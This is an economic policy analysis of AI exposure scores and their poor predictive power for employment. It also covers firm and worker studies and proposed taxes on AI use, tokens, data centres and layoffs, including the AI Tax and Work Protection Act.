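There are several reasons for caution. Meng and Chen made a similar comparison in the household survey and found an effect in the same direction, but it was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends. Causation could also run partly the other way. If a firm stops hiring junior analysts, the senior ones may give the routine work to Claude, which raises the occupation's automating share. The measure also describes an occupation's average use of one company's product. It would justify a higher rate for automating uses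 as a class, but an authority would still need its own evidence on whether a particular piece of software belonged in that class.

### How much variation the scores explain

A rough R-squared for a published estimate is t²/(t² + n − k), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, n is the number of occupations, and k is the number of quantities the regression estimates. Meng and Chen estimate that, across 686 occupations, employment grew 0.69 percentage points less between May 2022 and May 2025 for each standard deviation of observed exposure, with a standard error of 0.76. That makes t² about (0.69/0.76)² = 0.82, and dividing by about 660 gives an R-squared of roughly 0.001. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates. The results are approximate because the published standard errors allow for unequal variation across occupations.

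| Measure | Workers | Comparison | Approximate R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | All ages | Occupations in the same major group | 0.001 |
| Observed exposure | All ages | All occupations | 0.02 |
| Automating use of Claude | Ages 22–25 | All occupations | 0.05 |
| Automating use of Claude | Ages 41–49 | All occupations | 0.001 |

None of these figures comes close to the 0.14 that a score needed in the four-application example. The figure for all occupations is about the same as that for Frey and Osborne's probabilities over 2013 to 2018. AI may explain little of it, because the same regression for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, gave an effect more than half as large. Within a major group such as office and administrative support, where a levy most needs the score to be predictive, it has almost no predictive value.

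Noise makes these figures lower than the R-squared that matters for a levy, but employment changes do differ a great deal between occupations, even among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that early-career employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth. A higher rate for the most exposed fifth would therefore fall on many occupations where early-career employment was growing.

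Frank and colleagues combined several exposure scores and fitted the combination to unemployment from 2010 to 2020. Combining the scores helped predict unemployment, but the relationships between the scores and unemployment shifted within that decade. Higher scores on an index of computer use went with a higher risk of unemployment until about 2016, then the link weakened, and by 2020 higher scores went with a lower risk. Weights fitted to one period may therefore predict poorly in the next, and the study's data end before generative AI arrived.

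### Setting a rate when only the young lose

A tax authority would set the levy far too high if it estimated the harm using data on young workers alone. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, so a 19% shortfall in their employment amounts to less than 2% of all jobs in the exposed occupations. In the customer-support example, the levy came to 15 cents per dollar, assuming that half of the work handed to the software led to lost jobs or pay. If those losses occurred only among workers under 26, and they earned a tenth of the wages, the right rate would be 1.5 cents.

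The tax rate could depend on the age mix of an occupation, but not on the age of the person affected, because a firm buys the software before it decides whom not to hire. An authority could multiply each occupation's exposure score by the share of its workers who are under 26, which household surveys can estimate, and so tax software more heavily when it is aimed at work with many beginners. This would fit the evidence better than the score alone, though it assumes that beginners are harmed equally in every exposed occupation.

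Economic theory is divided on whether these losses justify a tax at all. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles base their case for a robot tax on workers who can no longer change occupation. The ADP data show nearly the opposite pattern. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, and the people affected are those who can most easily choose something else. On this view, slower hiring of young people into exposed occupations is partly a useful signal, and a tax that restored that hiring would delay their move to other work.

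Beraja and Zorzi's concern for displaced workers who can't borrow applies especially to the young, since few 23-year-olds have savings. A first job also provides training that later employers benefit from. A firm that replaces its trainees with software saves their wages now, but the industry may have fewer experienced staff in ten years, and the firm bears only part of that loss. It's too early to tell from the employment data whether this is happening, because today's young workers are only a few years into their careers.

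Because of how the losses occur, a tax on layoffs would miss most of them. A levy on software would reach them, but it would also raise the cost of tools for experienced workers in the same occupations, whose employment has grown. A lower payroll tax on workers in their first years of employment would be better targeted, because employers would get it only by hiring such workers. It would need no exposure score, but the government would also lose revenue on beginners whom firms would have hired anyway.

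## Studies of firms and users: why equal scores lead to different outcomes

Early-career employment has risen since 2022 in about three in ten of the most exposed occupations and fallen in the others. Studies of individual workers and firms help explain why equally exposed jobs fare differently. The earlier formula for taxing a customer-support application multiplied its exposure score by four other factors: the wage bill per dollar of spending, adoption, displacement, and the cost to other people when workers lose pay. All four can differ between occupations with the same score.

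### Who uses AI

Bick and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American adults aged 18 to 64 online in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. They identified each worker's occupation, listed its ten most important O\*NET tasks, and asked which of these the worker did and which they used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The table shows how much of the variation in use the published scores predict.

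| Exposure score | R-squared across occupations | R-squared across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = ½ | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.53 | – |
| Webb's patent score | 0.23 | – |
| A 2018 score for machine learning | 0.006 | – |

The scores do worse at predicting which individuals use AI. A worker's exact occupation accounts for 18% of the variation, and the better scores account for 8% or 9%. People who do the same task differ in their AI use because some workers use it for nearly everything and others for nothing. The task alone accounts for 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Habits also seem to spread from one task to another. Users with at least six months' experience applied AI to 0.4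 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, although people who are keen on AI may have started earlier.

Some of the largest errors are in clerical jobs, where the scores overpredict AI use. With δ = 1, they predict that 54% of receptionists use AI, but 8% do. The predicted and actual rates are 61% and 17% for medical secretaries, and 61% and 30% for customer service representatives. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, fixed procedures and limited technical training hold clerical workers back. Chief executives, who can decide for themselves how to work, use AI far more than their score predicts (80% against 52%).

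Low use doesn't by itself justify a low tax rate, because firms that don't buy the software don't pay the tax. The appropriate rate depends on how much work buyers hand over to the software per dollar spent, which a survey of workers can't measure. Such a survey also misses AI that people use without noticing. An AI agent that answers calls on its own has no user on the staff, so the survey could show little AI use in a call centre that was replacing people quickly.

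Records of chatbot conversations have a different fault, which is that the programs used to sort them can typically identify the activity but not the user's job. O\*NET's tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data, the matching O\*NET task is researching topics in her field. The program may instead label the work as analysing data to identify trends, a task that isn't on the professors' list. Over 15% of the ChatGPT conversations that Bick and colleagues examined were labelled as editing documents, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. The ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use in the records of three chatbots, compared with 22% in the survey.

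Researchers who then assign those tasks to occupations will attribute some people's AI use to jobs they don't hold. Bick and colleagues say this probably makes the occupation scores inaccurate, including observed exposure and the usage measures in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. That study's contrast between AI use that automates work and AI use that assists workers was the best evidence for taxing the two differently, and it relies on sorting conversations in this way.

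### Equal averages, different task mixes

An occupation's score is an average, and the same average can come from AI that does a little of every task or all of a few tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured both the average and how unevenly exposure is spread across tasks. They searched online résumés for people who build AI systems for their employers, extracted about a million descriptions of what those systems do, and matched them to O\*NET tasks with similar wording. Because the measure is based on each employer's systems, exposure differs between employers as well as occupations. JPMorgan Chase's systems forecast fraud and lending risk, while Walmart's manage prices and supplies, so accountants at the two firms may have different exposure.

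If task j has exposure εⱼ and importance wⱼ, with the importance weights adding up to 1, the average exposure is

m = Σ wⱼεⱼ

and the concentration is

C = Σ wⱼ(εⱼ − m)².

Concentration is zero when every task is equally exposed. The next table compares two invented occupations, each with five equally important tasks.

| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of tasks 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
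| Exposure of tasks 3, 4 and 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average exposure, m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Concentration, C | 0 | 0.24 |

In occupation B, AI takes over two tasks, and workers can spend the time saved on the other three. In occupation A, AI does part of every task, so workers have no unaffected tasks to move to. Hampole and colleagues estimate that raising average exposure by one standard deviation cuts an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while raising the concentration of exposure in a few tasks by one standard deviation increases that share by about 7.5%.

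Suppose occupations A and B are both one standard deviation above the typical job in average exposure, and that concentration has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.12. A is then one standard deviation below the mean in concentration, and B is one above it. A's share of employment falls by 22% (14.5% plus 7.5%), and B's falls by 7% (14.5% minus 7.5%). A levy based on the average score would treat them alike. Pairs with the same average exposure but such different concentration are fairly unusual, because the two measures tend to rise together (the correlation is 0.67). Telemarketers and sales managers are a less extreme real example. They have similar average exposure to software that automates customer service, but sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

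Hampole and colleagues base these estimates on firms that had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI specialists. These firms could adopt AI more cheaply than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption added 6.8 percentage points to a firm's employment growth over five years. Within firms, employment in jobs near the top of the pay scale, which are the most exposed, fell about 3.1% relative to jobs at the bottom. When the growth of their employers is included, these jobs gained slightly.

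AI exposure measured in this detail accounts for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment grew. That equals the threshold in the four-application example and is far more than most single scores explain. But about half of that 14% comes from differences in how much AI each occupation's employers use, which task lists don't measure. The study also covers only publicly traded companies that build their own AI, leaves out computer occupations, and ends in 2023, before generative AI had spread far.

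A test closer to today's AI gives weaker support for the role of concentration. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* scored the tasks in 283,484 British civil service job advertisements and tracked recruitment after ChatGPT's release. In the second year after the release, jobs with average exposure one standard deviation higher had about 10% fewer postings. The estimated effect of concentration was positive, as expected, but not statistically significant. Of the variation in exposure, 65% was between tasks within the same role and only 4% was between professions and grades, so a tax authority could infer very little about a civil servant's exposure from her profession and grade.

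### Bottlenecks

Hampole and colleagues assume that workers can move their time to other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, go further and assume that the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest, so doing one task badly spoils the whole output and doing it well makes the other tasks worth more.

A hypothetical worker has eight hours to spend on four tasks. The quality of each task is half the number of hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the four qualities. Without AI, she spends two hours on each task, so each quality is 1 and her output is 1. Software can do any task at a quality of 0.8, which is lower than her current quality.

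| Tasks automated | Her hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2⅔ | 1.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.05 |
| 4 | – | 0.41 |

Automating two of a worker's four tasks raises output to 2.56, although the software does them less well, because she can do the other two much better. The firm has more reason to keep her, and her pay may rise, yet the job would score as half automated on an index that adds up tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

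The protection that workers get from their remaining tasks can end suddenly. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's newsletter, considers a firm that spends $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay her. If it is her last task, the firm saves her whole wage. The essay therefore presents truck drivers as a greater concern than management consultants. Consultants have higher exposure scores, but driving is most of a long-haul trucker's job. A levy that followed the scores would put the lower rate on driving software, which could eliminate an entire occupation.

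The order of the tasks may matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also does the steps next to it. Six exposed steps in a row may be worth automating even when six scattered ones are not, because a person has to hand over and check the work at each scattered step. Two jobs with the same number of exposed steps could therefore have very different rates of AI adoption.

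Employers can also change which tasks make up a job, as firms do in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) after AI takes over some tasks. A study that relates wages to exposure but assumes each job's tasks stay the same can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. An authority that based its tax rates on such a study might tax the uses of AI that raise pay.

### When cheaper output keeps people employed

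Whether higher sales make up for the labour that AI saves depends on how strongly customers respond to price and how much of the price pays for the labour that AI replaces.

The same time saving can raise employment in one occupation and lower it in another when labour's share of costs differs. Suppose that in two industries a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.5%. In a translation agency, translators' pay is 80% of costs. AI halves the labour needed per page, and the agency passes on the saving by cutting its price by 40%. Sales rise to 2.15 times their old level, so the agency needs about 8% more translators (0.5 × 2.15 ≈ 1.08). In a phone company, customer service representatives' pay is 5% of costs. Halving the labour needed per call lowers the price of phone service by 2.5% and raises sales by about 4%, so the company needs about 48% fewer representatives (0.5 × 1.04 = 0.52).

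The example leaves out the cost of the software, and it assumes that firms pass on every saving and that the phone company doesn't improve its service by answering more calls. Still, it suggests that support work inside larger businesses is more vulnerable than its scores imply, while work that customers buy directly is less so. An authority could get the share of costs from company accounts, but the response to price is much harder to know in advance.

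Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, tested the combined effect with records covering nearly every American employer. They compared states and industries whose mix of occupations was more or less exposed. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by 7%, starting in 2021. (A ProMarket article on what appears to be the same research puts the gain at roughly 10% by 2024.) Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and didn't change significantly where AI can do the task alone. In the second case, firms produced more with about the same staff. However, the effects began before ChatGPT was released and may reflect other changes that reached the same industries after the pandemic.

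### The customer-support experiment

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer support agents while their employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The tool seems to have passed on the best agents' practices to beginners.

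In payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% behind that of their peers. This can be consistent with the finding that AI helps beginners, because that study measured the output of people who already had jobs. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, 30 of whom leave each year. If everyone resolves 14% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the centre needs 88 agents. It can get there without dismissing anyone by hiring 18 people instead of 30. That is 40% fewer beginners, although those it hires would learn faster.

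There is no evidence that this employer hired less. In the payroll data, young people's employment losses were associated with uses of AI that automate work, whereas the support tool assists workers. Replacement software bought by other firms could therefore explain the decline in hiring just as easily as the support tool could. Policymakers would need to know which explanation is right, because a tax on the support tool, which helped novices most, would be justified if the tool reduced hiring but not if the replacement software did.

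### Who can recover from losing a job

The harm from losing a job also depends on what the worker can fall back on. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of this for 356 occupations covering 96% of American workers. It combines workers' easily spendable savings, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, how many jobs there are where they live, and how many of them are 55 or older. An earlier study they cite found that workers aged 55 to 64 who lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

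Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adjust, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for ability to adjust. They include 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 965,000 receptionists. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that about 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women.

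A levy meant to match harm would therefore tax software for lawyers less than software for clerks, even when both jobs have the same exposure score. But AI use also falls furthest below what the scores predict in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues see clerical workers as natural candidates for training and encouragement to use AI, because they have the most unrealised gains. A high rate on all software for clerks would make that help more expensive, so the levy would have to distinguish tools that assist clerks from tools that replace them.

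The main version of the index counts older workers as vulnerable but not younger ones, although the young are the group whose employment has fallen behind since 2022. The index also misses differences in savings and prospects between people with the same job title, which can be large. The evidence behind it comes mostly from isolated layoffs, after which other employers were still hiring for similar work. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of remaining jobs may matter more than any worker's own circumstances.

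### What a government can observe

Because these differences multiply, two applications that both score 0.6 can warrant different taxes. Suppose that for each dollar firms spend on either one, employers pay $10 in wages for the tasks it performs and hand over a fifth of the exposed work. Half of the work handed to the first leads to lost jobs or pay, and each dollar lost costs others 40 cents. Workers affected by the second have other tasks to move to and savings to live on, so the figures are 10% and 20 cents. The right tax per dollar spent is 24 cents on the first (0.6 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) and 2.4 cents on the second (0.6 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2).

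Official statistics in the United States provide part of this information.

| What the levy needs | What the government can observe today | What it can't yet observe |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The share of firms using AI, by industry and size, from a Census Bureau survey | The work that firms hand to each product, and what they pay for it |
| Task mix | O\*NET's tasks and importance ratings, enough to estimate concentration | How the same job differs between employers, and which tasks depend on one another |
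| Product demand | Output and employment by industry, after the event | How much sales will rise when AI lowers costs |
| Ability to adjust | Savings, age and projected job growth by occupation | How hard it will be to find work if many similar jobs go at once |

The data on workers' ability to adjust are the most complete. Manning and colleagues drew on federal surveys for most of their index and needed a commercial source mainly for job locations. An authority could use these data now to choose between occupations with equal exposure scores, or to decide who should get help after a layoff.

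The adoption data are the least useful for setting rates, even though adoption is the easiest of the four to define. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but not which software does whose work, and it withholds many detailed figures. Hampole and colleagues had to infer which AI systems firms used from commercial résumé data, and Bick and colleagues had to pay for their own survey. Members of Congress have proposed making employers report jobs lost to AI, which would help measure displacement after it happens. To charge different rates for two applications aimed at the same occupation, an authority would also need buyers to report what each application does and how many hours of work it replaces.

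## Levies on automation that have been tried or proposed

Tax authorities don't collect reports on what each AI application does, and most of the levies legislators have written don't need them. Governments tax, or propose to tax, spending on machines, sales of AI, electricity, company shares and layoffs. None of the American proposals surveyed by Thomson Reuters or in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) sets a rate by exposure score. One bill does distinguish AI that cuts labour costs from AI that doesn't, but only for some models.

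### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea reduced a subsidy for automation equipment in 2017, which newspapers inaccurately called the first tax on robots. Companies could previously subtract 3% to 7% of the equipment's cost from their tax bill, depending on their size, and the change lowered this credit by up to two percentage points. For a company whose credit fell from 3% to 1%, the after-credit cost of a 100 million won machine rose from 97 million to 99 million won, or about 2%.

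The government needed little information to cut the subsidy. Companies already reported what they spent on equipment, and the rate depended on who bought a machine, regardless of whose work the machine did. The subsidy fell as much for a welding robot that replaced three workers as for a lifting machine that reduced the strain on those workers' backs.

South Korea had 710 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023, the highest density in the world, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The smaller credit therefore didn't stop automation, though it may have slowed it. Comparing employment before and after the change can't show whether it did, because the government also raised the minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018, which gave companies a new reason to buy machines.

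### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on August 6, 2026. The House sent it to the Committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. The bill would tax large AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care.

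An AI company would pay whichever is larger:

2% × the market value of its tokens, or 3% × its revenue from AI.

In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said that taxing the larger of the two amounts stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At rates of 3% on sales and 2% on token value, the token calculation matters only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the sales, as could happen at a company with a large free service. A company that sells $100 million of AI and processes another $80 million worth of tokens for free users would owe 2% of $180 million, or $3.6 million, instead of 3% of $100 million, or $3 million. This assumes that free use counts. The bill tracker PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* describes the base as tokens processed, while the press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction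 of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes it as tokens sold.

The sponsors say the tax would help offset the tax break that companies get when they automate a job, but at the starting rates it would offset very little. An employer that replaces $1 million of wages with $200,000 of AI removes $153,000 of payroll tax, while a 3% levy on the AI would bring in $6,000.

The bill's rates start at 2% and 3% and rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. It measures unemployment with U-4, a government figure that adds people who have given up looking for work to the officially unemployed. Tying the rates to unemployment means nobody has to predict which occupations will shrink. But unemployment rises in every recession, so the rates would go up even if AI had displaced nobody. U-4 would also miss most of the slowdown in hiring young people, which has hardly shown up in unemployment figures.

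Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job loss are wrong. But the amount raised depends on AI sales. At the starting rates, $100 billion of annual AI revenue would produce $3 billion in tax, no matter how few jobs disappeared.

The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses but otherwise charges sellers the same rate for every application, including the scan-marking tool for radiologists and the customer-service agent.

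### The charge on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so there may be no seller to tax. For these models, the bill instead taxes companies that run them "to reduce workforce costs". This provision is the closest any of the American bills comes to an application-specific levy.

The press release does not define the phrase. Treasury would write rules for the tax with the Commerce and Labor departments, so they may set the working definition. Their choice matters a great deal because companies can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or, as Anthropic points out in its policy proposals, to do more with the same number.

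The next table applies three possible tests to a call centre with 100 representatives that installs an open-weight tool. Where the tool works, it lets each representative handle 14% more calls.

| What happens in the following year | Payroll (last year = 100) | Is payroll lower than last year? | Is payroll per call lower? | Is payroll lower than it would have been without the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
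| Calls stay level and the tool works | 88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calls grow by 14% and the tool works | 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calls fall by 12% and the tool saves no time | 88 | Yes | No | No |
| Calls stay level, the tool saves no time, and the centre moves to a town where pay is 10% lower | 90 | Yes | Yes | No |

Payroll records are enough for a comparison with last year, but a tax based on that comparison would fall on the third company, whose tool did nothing, and miss the second, which would have hired 14 more people without its tool. Only the last test isolates the effect of the tool, but no record shows what a company's payroll would have been without it. None of the tests distinguishes a coaching tool from an agent that answers calls, since both reduce the staff needed for a given number of calls.

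The tax would often be too small to justify a dispute over whether a company owes it. A company that runs its own model makes no sales, so its tax would presumably be 2% of what its tokens would have cost from a commercial seller. If that is $50,000 a year, the tax is $1,000, and an auditor could easily spend more than that settling the question.

The clause also treats identical software differently. A hospital that runs a scan-marking tool on an open-weight model would owe nothing if the tool saved no labour. If the same tool ran on a model rented from an AI company, that company would pay 3% of the sale and could pass the charge on in the price.

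### A forecast of 97 million lost jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, is the closest lawmakers have come to combining task scores with a robot tax. Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior member on the Democratic side, had asked his staff to examine how AI and automation could affect workers.

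The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each of the 15,638 tasks that O\*NET lists for 774 occupations in one of four classes: impossible to automate within ten years, possible with a human in the loop, partly possible, or fully possible. The question covered robots and other machines as well as chatbots. The staff then averaged the answers for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, as Eloundou and colleagues do.

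So far this is an ordinary exposure score with a single rater. The staff then converted each occupation's score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 employment. They estimated that 83% of customer service representatives, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers would be displaced. Their total across all occupations was 97 million jobs, or roughly three in five American jobs.

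Nearly all the difficulty of using scores in a tax comes from that conversion. It doesn't separately account for the cost of the technology, employers who don't adopt it, or extra sales when prices fall. The customer-support example assumed that a tenth of the exposed work would end in lost jobs or pay, which gave a tax of 15 cents per dollar of software. If 83% of the wages disappeared instead, the same formula would give $1.83 per dollar. The staff's forecast is for ten years ahead, so it needn't conflict with a lower figure for next year, but a tax has to apply next year too.

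The forecast also includes the loss of about 2.5 million home health and personal care aide jobs, although the number of personal care aides grew fast after Frey and Osborne rated them as high risk.

The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis has all the limitations of ChatGPT. They call for a robot tax on large corporations, with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI, but don't specify a rate or link the tax to the scores.

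### Token taxes and the business exemption

Several people in the technology industry have accepted or proposed a flat charge on AI use. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model usage; Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would accept a 10% tax on tokens; and Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots. Casar argues that a token tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

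Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a government could collect a tax on AI tokens. The AI company would add a percentage to each customer's token bill and pass it to the government. The paper doesn't recommend a rate. The revenue would go to the country where the customer uses the model, wherever the model runs, so countries without AI companies would also receive some.

Rates would differ between families of models only because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. Customers can't see how many tokens a model used internally to produce an answer, so a company could misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check it. A cloud company would first estimate the count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard amount based on average use, and if that failed too, an auditor would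 look inside the system. A firm that runs a model on its own machines has no cloud company to count for it, which Irwin and colleagues list among the problems still to solve. The House bill would tax the users of open-weight models because of this same gap.

The proposal exempts AI that businesses buy, following Korinek and Lockwood's argument for taxing only final consumption. This exemption fits poorly with the proposal's purpose. Irwin and colleagues describe a robot tax as a way to stop favouring AI over human workers when companies choose between them, but those companies are business buyers and would pay nothing.

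Gordon and Patel object that a token tax on business use falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A government with a uniform token tax therefore has to either miss the purchases that displace workers or also tax all the business purchases that don't. The best reason for wanting an application-specific levy is that it is meant to avoid this choice, but the government would need to identify which purchases displace workers.

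Irwin and colleagues also rate seven kinds of robot tax on how easily an auditor could check them and how much they might discourage innovation. A token tax rates best, with high auditability and low risk to innovation. An automation levy, which companies pay when automation causes layoffs, rates low on auditability. The ratings are the judgments of Irwin and colleagues, who favor a token tax, but the low rating for automation levies is consistent with the difficulty with "workforce costs" in the House bill.

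### Electricity, servers and shares

Faivre and Cen distinguish several harms that AI can shift onto others: environmental pressure on local communities, displacement of workers and creators, and wider risks from rapid development. A tax that fits one of these harms can be badly suited to the others, as with the bills on data centres.

Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed use. Electricity companies already meter this use, and it tracks the strain on local power supplies fairly closely. But it can't be used to identify whose work a data centre does. A company that generates video advertisements might use far more power than one that processes invoices and displace fewer people.

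Other bills, from Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner, would stop companies from deducting the whole cost of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. On $10 million of servers, at the 21% corporate rate, an immediate deduction saves $2.1 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, but at 7% interest the delay would cost the company about $260,000. Ending the immediate deduction would therefore be like a 2.6% tax on the servers, close to the size of South Korea's change. Wyden also wants to tax data-centre operators' gross receipts and give priority to people hurt by the spread of AI when spending the money.

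Critics of these bills argue for neutral tax treatment, which would not require the government to know what the AI does, but they disagree about what neutrality means. Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, want the same treatment for every business investment, so that a server gets the same deduction as a lathe. They would tax the resulting profits instead, and warn that the bills could push data centres overseas. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, want AI and automation treated on roughly equal terms with labour, which for them means less generous deductions.

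A tax on computing power has drawn similar objections. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax and rejects its two usual justifications, slowing AI's rise and protecting the tax base. Gordon and Patel add that the base of a tax on training would shrink, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing.

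Sanders has since moved away from taxing use. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI businesses with more than $200 million in gross receipts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. A one-time tax doesn't change the price of the next AI agent a company buys, so it can distribute the gains from AI but can't influence how employers use it.

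Gordon and Patel would rather raise money by taxing income from capital more heavily. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, which finds that AI would lower federal debt in 30 years by 39 to 49 percentage points of national output, from a projected 175%. The largest reduction comes in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to people at the top. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level of 101%. Sean Bray, also of the Tax Foundation, doubts there is much displacement to tax yet. He told Bloomberg Government that AI has so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them.

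### Charging for layoffs after they happen

The United States has in effect taxed layoffs since the 1930s through unemployment insurance, which pays part of a worker's lost wage for a limited time. Employers fund it through a payroll tax with an "experience rating", which raises the tax on an employer's remaining workers as it lets more workers go. The Japan Times (2023) describes the rating's original purpose as discouraging layoffs. The state agency knows which former employees claimed benefits, so it doesn't have to predict layoffs or determine whether AI, a recession or poor management caused them.

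An employer's unemployment insurance tax is often much smaller than the benefits its laid-off workers collect. States cap the tax rate, and AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that companies with many layoffs may therefore not pay for their full effect on the system. Federal law also lets states tax as little as the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. Suppose a call centre in a state with that minimum and a top rate of 5.4% dismisses 50 of its 100 representatives. If each collects $350 a week for 20 weeks, the benefits come to $350,000. The centre would pay at most $378 a year for each of the 50 remaining workers, or $18,900 in total, and would need more than 18 years to cover the benefits. If it dismissed everyone, it would have no payroll left to tax.

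The design has a further drawback when software can replace workers. An employer that has laid off staff pays a higher tax on those who remain, which makes them slightly more expensive to keep.

Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole's *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008) proposes a tax on layoffs, which avoids both problems. In their basic model, the tax equals the benefits that the dismissed worker will receive, or $7,000 a person in the call centre. If an AI agent saves the centre $5,000 for each representative it replaces, the centre now keeps its representatives. This is the right outcome because replacing them would cost the insurance fund more than the centre would gain. If the agent saves $20,000 for each representative, the centre still replaces them, and the tax covers their benefits.

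Blanchard and Tirole lower the tax for firms that couldn't afford it, because companies usually lay people off when they are short of money. An employer that replaces staff with AI to raise its profits may be better able to pay. The tax also covers only the cost of benefits. If dismissed workers spend less in local shops, or never recover their old pay, the harm is larger than $7,000.

Unlike a tax based on exposure scores, a layoff tax doesn't require separate estimates of adoption and displacement, because it applies only when both have happened. Like unemployment insurance, though, it doesn't charge firms for workers they never hire.

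Insurance can also help workers without charging the employer for each layoff. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of one such scheme for workers whom AI disrupts, and Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues for going beyond the present system. A scheme that pays after a loss needs records of who lost work and what they earned, which payroll and claims data mostly contain. Freelancers are the main gap, since many neither pay in nor qualify.

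### Bills to record AI layoffs

To tax only layoffs caused by AI, a government would need to know the cause of each layoff. Under several proposals, governments would begin to collect that information.

- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. It would also improve the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for occupations affected by automation.
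- A bill that Jacobs introduced with colleagues would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.
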